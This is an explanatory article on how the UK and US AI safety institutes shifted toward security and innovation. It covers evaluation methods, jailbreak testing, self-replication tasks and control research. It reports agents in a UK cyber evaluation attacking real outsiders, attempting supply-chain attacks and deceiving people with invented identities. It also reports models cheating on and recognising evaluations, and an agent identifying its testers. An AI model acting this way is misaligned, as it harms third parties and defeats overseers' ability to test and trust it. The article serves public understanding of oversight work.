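# How Government AI Safety Institutes Turned Toward Security and Innovation

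## What AI safety institutes were created to do, and how to tell whether they have drifted

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by autumn 2024.

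The British and American bodies have both since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A new name does not prove that the work has changed, and readers can judge whether it has only if they know what governments wanted these bodies to do.

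### The Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, took part along with the European Union. The government published their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm comes from people who misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The signatories linked unintentional harm to "issues of control", where a system does things nobody wanted.

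A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or of lasting, society-wide damage, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop or correct. Misuse and loss of control were both concerns from the beginning. The UK government listed them, along with sudden leaps in capability, as the harms that summit attendees found particularly pressing when it reported on the summit to Parliament.

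The signatories also promised to develop "relevant public sector capability", and the British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. It gave its reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them. No common standard existed, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons, which only governments hold. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and its early tests were to cover four areas:

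- capabilities that would help someone do harm, such as skill in cybercrime, biology or chemistry
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself

The White House announced the American institute after an executive order on AI and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported at the time. In 2024 it had only about a dozen staff and $10 million, according to Araujo and colleagues, compared with about £100 million and dozens of researchers in Britain.

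### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation measures what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, under conditions that the tester sets. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. The institutes mostly get access to models through voluntary agreements, which a developer may leave without legal penalty. In its first account of its methods, the British AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it could not test every model, so it chose models by their likely risk, which it estimated partly from the computing power used to train them.

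It described the procedure in more detail that October, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Because a developer may be days from launch, the staff design and approve the experiments before the model arrives, and draft the report with room for the results. They then ask for both the version that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. They ask for the second version because a model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't show whether it could.

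Testing then goes through up to three tiers. The first uses automated question sets and tasks, and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If it turns up something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of work by outside experts, and perhaps a "human uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Throughout, testers try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, giving it software tools or training it further. They compare its scores with those of people or earlier models. The developer receives a report, ideally before release, and the public sees only a selection of the results.

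The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a good example of the published results of this process. Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended system. It advised organizations to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

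No evaluation of this kind certifies a model as safe, as the British institute has said since its founding. If anything, evaluation has become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. By July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* included a report of cheating in all of the British institute's own cyber capability evaluations.

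### Testing, standards and regulation

Suppose a tester finds that a model can coach a beginner through the hard steps of making a toxin. The tester can tell the developer. A standard-setter can describe how to run that test and what safeguards a careful company would add. A regulator can order the developer to add them and punish it if it refuses.

AI safety institutes do a lot of testing and some standard-setting. In July 2026, for example, their international network completed its first guide to best practice (AI Security Institute, 2026). Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and contrast them with the EU AI Office, which tests models but also enforces a law. The British government wrote at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

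Governing catastrophic risk requires measuring dangerous capabilities, studying loss of control, setting the thresholds at which a capability calls for action, compelling developers to act when their models cross one, handling incidents, and informing the public. The founding plans gave the institutes the measurement and research, and part of the work of informing the public.

Developers still make most of the decisions about thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. In all the policies METR had studied a year earlier, the companies had chosen their own thresholds. The British institute was also working on thresholds by late 2024, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.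 On incidents, the British founding document offered only to support a process through which academics and the public could report harms. Neither the British nor the American institute could compel a developer to do anything.

So an institute that did everything its founders asked would still leave much of the job undone. Those gaps are a serious weakness, but they don't count as drift because they existed from the start.

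### What counts as drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's mandate or work away from its founding purpose. The term comes from research on social enterprises, such as lenders to the poor that gradually move to richer clients. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, extended it to organizations in general and defined drift as a break that outsiders see between what an organization does and what they took it to be. That definition suits a study of reputation but works badly for institutes that change their names, since a new name can make outsiders see a break even when the work has not changed.

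Two of their other ideas are more useful here. They separate changes to an organization's core from changes at its edges, and they argue that drift can be a sensible adaptation that makes an organization look less authentic but more responsive to its surroundings. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) objected in a reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, that theorists need an account of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". This objection matters for the British institute because its founding document covered both biased outputs and AI help with acquiring weapons. Almost any change of priorities would look like drift from that whole document, but far fewer would if judged only against catastrophic risk.

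Three other kinds of change are easy to confuse with drift, and the first is relabeling. The British body had three names in 2023 alone (Foundation Model Taskforce, Frontier AI Taskforce, AI Safety Institute), but the Center for AI Safety judged that its purpose stayed the same throughout. The "Super Intelligence" in CAISSI's name is also partly a relabeling. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new "SI" label as part of a wider effort by the president and technology executives to change how people talk about AI.

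Another form of drift is narrowing, where an institute gives up part of its remit. How much this matters depends on which part it gives up. An institute can stop testing for bias and be as useful against catastrophe as before, but if it stops studying loss of control, it has given up some of its core work.

The last is a justified response to a new threat. Two years before the Mythos evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so an institute that moved people into cybersecurity in the meantime may have been responding to a real change in what models could do. That reading would be supported if evidence of the threat came before the move, and if the risk those people had previously worked on had shrunk or been taken on by another organization.

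Suppose a National AI Safety Laboratory has forty researchers. Twenty test models for help with weapons and hacking, twenty study whether models deceive their overseers, and the laboratory publishes a summary of every test. If a new minister renames it the AI Growth Laboratory and gives a speech about prosperity, but the researchers keep running the same tests and publishing the same summaries, the laboratory has not drifted. Now suppose instead that it keeps its old name, but over two years its managers move the twenty deception researchers to a team that helps domestic companies win foreign contracts, and start sending test results only to the developers. The laboratory has then drifted, because it has stopped half of its original research and no longer publishes its results.

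Five checks tell these two laboratories apart, and they apply equally to real ones:

1. The stated mandate: what the government and the body now write about its purpose, set beside the founding documents.
2. The actual work: what its staff test and study, and what they have stopped testing and studying.
3. Legal powers: what it can require of a developer, and whether a law or only a minister's decision keeps it in being.
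4. Independence: how far politicians and developers can influence its findings, through money, appointments or access to models.
5. Publication: how much it tells the public, how soon, and whether that includes findings that embarrass a company or the body itself.

The mandate is the easiest of these to read but probably the weakest evidence of drift. The AI Security Institute still writes on its home page that governments must help make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", a goal that would fit either imaginary laboratory.

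Independence is harder to judge, because pressure on an institute may leave no trace. The British institute is a directorate of a government department. It advertises £66 million a year in funding and the backing of the prime minister's office, and this support also gives ministers leverage over it. Its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the think tank CEPA noted in *Britain sets AI safety standards*. A developer that dislikes a finding can decline to share its next model. Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts worry that close ties with developers, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

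### What "security" can leave out, and why "innovation" can conflict with a warning

In ordinary use, security means protection against an adversary. That definition covers a large share of catastrophic risk, including biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but it fits accidents and loss of control less well. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control under malfunctions rather than malicious use. When ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarized their report, it put loss of control under the heading "Other Risks".

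A remit limited to attackers could miss the kind of behavior the British institute found in its own tests. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that the institute had reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the task. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their filters against cyber misuse, so the numbers are a poor guide to everyday use, but nobody had told the models to attack outsiders.

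A body with "security" in its name found and disclosed this, so the word alone does not show that an institute has drifted. The British founding document covered both safety and security, and a broad-minded director can treat a misbehaving model as a security problem. The narrower risk lies in how a government words the mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the American center to focusing its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include loss of control. "Demonstrable" is also a demanding standard for a danger whose worst forms nobody has yet seen, and which an institute would want to study before anyone could demonstrate them.

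Promoting innovation can conflict with the duty to warn that comes with testing for catastrophic risk, because a warning can delay a product, frighten customers or give a foreign government grounds for new rules. In 2023 the British government kept the two jobs apart. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the new institute took over the earlier taskforce's safety research, while the work of finding uses for AI and strengthening national capability stayed elsewhere in the department. CAISI combines the two jobs. It evaluates American models, serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

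The two aims are often compatible. The British government argued in 2023 that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it, and a company that quietly fixes a flaw before launch loses little. The aims conflict when the flaw is serious, the fix is slow and the launch is near. A CAISI official who published a warning at that moment could give foreign regulators the argument that the center is supposed to resist.

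## The British institute's change of name in February 2025

The AI Security Institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had set it up to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", but within months it was working mainly on the dangers of AI. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) warned that better models could worsen the threats from hacking and biology. The report argued that a neutral body had to test for these threats, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

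The government had little expertise to build on. When the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed only one frontier AI researcher. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers by the following February. Three of the seven members of his first advisory board were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The board also included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The early outside partners were similarly varied. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, studied how AI might help hackers, while the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, lent its two founders to design tests of AI's social effects.

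The AI Safety Institute replaced the taskforce in November 2023 and inherited both kinds of work. It also tested for social harms, so its remit was broader than the agenda of the Bletchley summit. That agenda concentrated on misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*.

### The old list of risks and the new one

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and the UK government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, give the details. The table compares them with the testing priorities in the 2023 founding document.

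| Risk | Founding document, November 2023 | Announcement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed |
| Weak safeguards on models | Listed | In the speech only |
| Loss of control | Listed | In the speech only |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Ruled out |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Ruled out |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Listed | Not mentioned |
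| Privacy and psychological harm | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not listed | Added, with a new team |

Bias is the topic most clearly dropped. Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's testing areas, so its mention is odder. The nearest items on the old list were disinformation and trust in institutions, and Kyle may have wanted to reassure people who suspected that a government body testing chatbots for disinformation would end up policing opinions. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said of the staff.

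The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research organization, to assess whether models have scientific abilities with both peaceful and military uses. This was less of a departure than it sounded, because the UK government had written in 2023 that the institute would draw on defense and national security experts.

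The meaning of "security" had changed since the institute's founding document, which used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attackers, such as someone trying to steal data from a model. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to plan a biological attack came under "AI safety", which covered all harms, deliberate or accidental. In Munich, Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country and its people. The institute could therefore move much of what it had called safety under the new name without changing its tests.

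Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", a few minutes after mentioning DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. Open models were already in the institute's scope, so the bigger news was his plan for the findings. Britain would share them with allies, he said, but "we can't discuss these results publicly". Although the institute has kept publishing evaluations of American models such as Claude Mythos Preview, his remark was a warning that the public might hear less about some models than foreign governments do.

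### The promise that the work would not change

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release. In a television interview, which Brooksl reported for the news agency ITN, he said he was renaming the institute because he wanted to be honest with the public about what it already did. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the new name as a better fit for the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on".

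This is hard to reconcile with what the institute had published on bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute described two studies of its own. In the first, researchers repeated an earlier experiment on image generators and found that newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes. When prompted for "a poor white person", some models still produced people who mostly did not look white.

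In the second study, which was new, the researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then asked a language model to recommend a career as if it were the teenager's friend. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian. The institute wrote that it was expanding this kind of work, and it had just hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts.

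The institute did study bias, so it was a change when ministers said after February 2025 that it would not focus on it. Kyle's more careful wording was more accurate. He told Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias, and it probably never had. Even in early 2024 the institute planned to concentrate its social research on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of AI, was one of the harshest critics of the renaming, but she agreed with Kyle on this point. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she said the focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". She thought the rename achieved little and wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use AI.

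Loss of control matters more for catastrophic risk, and some early readers thought the government had dropped that too. David Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the chance of AI "running amok". The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, similarly complained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an airplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

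The press release does not mention loss of control, which makes this conclusion understandable, but Kyle discussed the risk in his speech. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". In the written statement he cited Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 on possible risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks. He repeated the warning in a letter (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology.

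These documents rebut the claim that ministers had removed loss of control from the remit, but they are weaker evidence about the work itself. Criminal misuse got a named team and a partner ministry, whereas Kyle promised no team, partner or money for research on loss of control. The institute nevertheless kept doing that research. It now lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control and autonomy among its research areas. When an MP asked about the subject in early 2026, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the institute's research. The list also includes how AI might influence people's views and how society can adapt to the technology, so a good part of the social research survived as well.

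### Paris, growth and Anthropic

Three days before the Munich speech, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. This was the third meeting in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and its agenda was much wider. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) calls for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and for action on energy use, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission.

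The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The second complaint is fair, because the declaration contains nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety. A government that cared mainly about catastrophic risk could have found it inadequate. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies the social effects of data and AI, said it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with.

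Many people suspected another motive, which was to align Britain with the United States. JD Vance, the American vice president, had told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer read the new name as part of a British strategy of aligning with Donald Trump. Nine months later, Opinio Juris' legal commentary *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) likewise treated the summit and the renaming as a turn away from safety and toward American priorities. Downing Street denied such a motive, and a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), "This isn't about the US."

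The timing fits the critics' explanation, but it is only circumstantial evidence. Ministers had their own reasons to prefer "security", and Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation for Paris months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The two explanations are also compatible, since a government that already thought bias was a distraction would have found it convenient to say so in a week when the US government was paying attention.

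The name change also came during a government push for economic growth. In January 2025 the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Kyle opened the Munich speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promising new jobs and an end to slow growth. He presented the institute as part of this effort, arguing that businesses would only use AI they trusted and that testing was no barrier to the market. The Conservatives had made the same argument in 2023, but Kyle put far more emphasis on growth. Criticism of this shift has continued. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026), a record of debates, quotes the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell telling a minister that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while moving its language from safety to growth.

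On the day of the speech, the government also published an agreement with Anthropic that Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the day before. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans to explore how AI could improve public services, help scientists and support startups. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves the government free to buy from any supplier.

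Under the same memorandum, the department and Anthropic would continue their research on the security risks of AI through the company's partnership with the institute, in order "to enable the significant AI opportunities". A new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute's testers, had negotiated the deal. But one minister was now responsible both for examining the company's models and for a partnership meant to spread their use. If the institute found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it could embarrass its own department. Nothing in the memorandum shows that this has happened, but the conflict of interest is real, and hard to avoid while the institute is part of the department.

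### Military use and the harms left without a home

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research organization, objected to this closeness. She had led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce in 2023. Her main concern was military use, because she took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defense, just as the large developers were starting to offer their models for national security work. In her view, the models are themselves a security risk, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. A light inspection in the name of security could make them look ready when they were not. She wanted evaluations as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, by people "insulated from industry partnerships".

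Part of her argument goes beyond what the government had announced. Kyle described the partnership as research into what models can do, and the institute has never claimed to certify a model for any use, military or civilian. But a defense ministry that wants to buy a model could cite a reassuring test result, regardless of what the testers wrote about its limits. Her point about independence is stronger, because the Anthropic deal was announced the same day.

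Birtwistle spoke for those who worried about everyday harms. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reproduces at length a statement in which he welcomed fast action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would take the subject on. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he mentioned past scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change another "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

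In both the statement and the letter, Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a program that funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. The challenge had apparently ended by November 2025, when Narayan (2025), in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "we ran" it, and otherwise relied on regulators and on existing equality and data protection law.

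Narayan defended that approach in February 2026 before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, which could leave a gap when private companies use AI. Narayan replied that equality law covers private employers. He also acknowledged that regulators mostly check whether a system complies with the law after its release, and he presented the institute as the body that examines models beforehand. His answers make Birtwistle's objection more precise. People who suffer discrimination from an AI system still have laws to rely on, but the government's specialists in testing models before release no longer prioritise bias.

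### The case for a narrower remit

Hogarth, still the chair in 2025, said the institute's focus had been on security "from the start". The early history mostly supports this. The taskforce had the head of GCHQ on its board before the institute existed, and some of the planned tests depended on state secrets. In its first round of misuse testing, the institute concentrated on chemical and biological capabilities and on hacking.

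There is also a practical argument for dropping bias from the institute's work. A small team that tests for everything will test some things badly. Universities can study biased career advice without classified information, but they can't easily study whether an unreleased model would help someone build a chemical weapon. There is a political argument too. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. The institute relies on American companies for voluntary access to their models, so it had good reason to keep its work on weapons and loss of control separate from that dispute.

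This is a reasonable defense of the decision, though nobody has shown that the bias studies were putting the other work at risk. The defense also depends on ministers leaving the rest of the remit alone. The government has not carried out its plan to put the institute into law, and Kyle needed only a speech and a press release to rule out work on bias, so a later minister could remove loss of control from the remit in the same way.

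## What the British institute has done since its renaming

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the institute's work would not change. Three months later the institute published a detailed description of that work, and its staff have since written dozens of posts about what they have tested and found. Some of the work is secret, but enough is public to check his promise.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* opens in the government's newer language, placing AI at the heart of a plan for economic growth and saying that public trust depends on security. The rest reads much more like the founding document. Three of its eleven research areas concern misuse: hacking, other crime, and science that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Three more concern loss of control. In the first, researchers test whether a model could escape its operators' restrictions.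 In the second, they design restrictions meant to hold even against a model that is working to defeat them. In the third, they look for ways to guarantee that AI systems are honest, including systems far more capable than people.

The agenda's passage on alignment says there are "no known reliable methods" for preventing sufficiently capable AI systems from getting around safeguards and causing harm. In his Munich speech, Kyle had not promised a team for loss of control, but the agenda shows that the institute was assigning researchers to the problem.

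The table shows the eleven areas alongside the 72 posts the AI Security Institute published on its blog between the renaming and 26 October 2026.

| Subject | Research areas, May 2025 | Blog posts, March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 | 18 |
| Misuse | 3 | 12 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 7 |
| Societal effects | 2 | 7 |
| Methods, tools and announcements | 2 | 28 |

The count assigns each post to one row based on its title and one-line summary. Leaving out the last row, 41% of the other 44 posts are about loss of control, 27% about misuse, and 16% each about safeguards and societal effects. Some choices are debatable. A post about models cheating in tests could count as methods, and one about grants for alignment research is partly an announcement. Without those two, loss of control would still be the largest category, with 16 posts.

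Counting posts is a rough measure because it gives a short note the same weight as a year of experiments. It also understates the institute's work on misuse. The institute deliberately left its chemical and biological work out of the agenda, and only one of the twelve misuse posts is about biology, while eight are about hacking. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute also works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats, and little of that work is likely to appear on a blog. Misuse could well make up a larger share of the institute's work than loss of control. But the count does rule out the fear that the institute would study only misuse.

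No post by the institute has bias or discrimination as its stated subject, so ministers carried out that part of the change. The institute kept its wider social research and added "societal resilience", which its agenda describes as a new activity for 2025. This covers problems such as overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents trade with each other. However, the most recent post on societal effects dates from 8 June 2026, and the institute published 18 others between then and late October, five of them about loss of control. That period is too short to show a lasting shift away from societal research, but the gap would be worrying if it continued for another year.

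### Open models, safeguards and persuasion

The institute has studied how quickly dangerous skills spread to AI models that anyone can download. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and alter them. In July 2026 the institute compared leading models of both kinds on hacking tasks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint assessment with the American center that month also found that Kimi K3, an open model, was behind the leading American models.

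The size of the gap matters because open models lack reliable safeguards. A developer that discovers criminals using its closed model can close their accounts or strengthen its filters, but users of an open model can train it not to refuse, as the institute pointed out in its agenda. So when a closed model with good safeguards gains a new hacking skill, defenders may have only four to seven months before an open model can do something similar. The comparison covers only hacking, and the delay in biology could be longer or shorter.

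In October 2026 the institute tested one possible remedy in biology, which is to remove dangerous material from a protein model's training data so that the model never learns the harmful ability. The institute found that this filtering blocked that ability without much damage to the model's others. The protection might not last, though, if someone downloaded the model and trained it further. On the same day, the institute published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published description. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection.

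The evidence on safeguards is more encouraging for closed models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of its evaluations. The institute measured how much expert effort it took to "jailbreak" models, or get past their safeguards and obtain help with a forbidden task. One model took 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier. That figure applies only to certain kinds of malicious request, and safeguards varied widely between models, so it does not represent the industry's average rate of progress. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

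The same study covered skills that a model would need to escape human control. The AI Security Institute grouped its tests of autonomy into basic skills that more dangerous ones depend on, simplified versions of AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. Models were improving at some of these skills. According to the agenda, staff build such tests by breaking an ability like self-replication into its parts and writing tasks for each part in mock websites and networks. By May 2025 they had 50 such tasks for self-replication. One tests whether a model can secretly copy out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job. Passing shows that a model could do this under favorable conditions but doesn't show that it would try.

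Research on monitoring AI systems accounts for several more of the posts on loss of control.

The criminal misuse team used a simpler method early on. Its researchers worked with government partners to write requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded each request many times, gave the versions to a range of models, and had another language model grade every answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and a single question, whereas a real fraudster can keep asking. The tests also measured whether a model complied, not whether its advice would have worked.

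Some of the work that the table lists under societal effects, such as the research on persuasion and deception, also bears on catastrophic risk. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds. In another study, the institute had people and chatbots play a game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to lie. A chatbot can take either part, so researchers can measure both how well it deceives people and how well it detects their lies. The institute described these abilities as a critical link in the chain leading to loss of control, since a system that can manipulate people could manipulate the people in charge of it.

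### A failure in the institute's own tests

The institute's most direct evidence about loss of control came from an accident. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents acted against real people and organizations without permission. This was the incident in which a model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The agents also invented human identities and used them to try to deceive people, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt. Moody disliked the word "rogue" because he thought it gives software a personality and hides the issues that matter. He had a point, because the institute itself had loosened the agents' restrictions, but unrequested attacks on outsiders still fit what the institute means by loss of control.

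The institute published three follow-up posts within a month. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. On 1 October the institute described how it had tightened the security of its tests and what remained to be done. On 23 October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the original incident.

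The episode is good evidence that the institute still releases findings that embarrass developers and itself, since it would have published much less if it had wanted to protect its reputation. The episode also shows that testing can create risk. A report by outside investigators would be more credible than the institute's account of its own mistakes.

An earlier experiment, described in April 2026, had suggested that the test environments leaked information. Staff placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. It did no harm, but a model that can recognize its testers might behave better for them than for anyone else, which would make reassuring results hard to trust.

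### Staff and money

The institute grew from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 30 by that May. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, some of them from the intelligence agencies, and by October the AI Security Institute was advertising that it had over 100 technical staff. These two figures don't quite match, since technical staff should be only part of the total, but either one means that the technical team has about tripled in two years.

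The institute receives £66 million a year. At that rate, the taskforce's original £100 million would last about 18 months. The annual funding comes to a little under £660,000 for each technical employee, far more than a government salary, so much of it presumably goes on computing power, other staff and research grants.

The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The office gave no separate figure for the institute. If a fifth of the £500 million went to testing, it would equal a year and a half of the institute's present funding.

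On these measures the government has not starved the institute, which is one way a body can drift without anyone changing its mandate.

### Access without legal power

The institute depends on developers for more than ordinary access to their models. In November 2025 it published the results of alignment tests on three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. Anthropic has also let the institute attack early versions of the company's filters for blocking dangerous requests, and some developers give it special access to tools for training their models further. The institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the resilience of society.

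Developers who cooperate with the institute get free expert help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. Companies want to learn of such vulnerabilities before criminals exploit them, and this shared interest explains why the arrangement has worked as well as it has. Yet the institute has no legal power to compel developers, who may refuse any part of the arrangement, including early access, a version without safeguards, or enough time to test properly.

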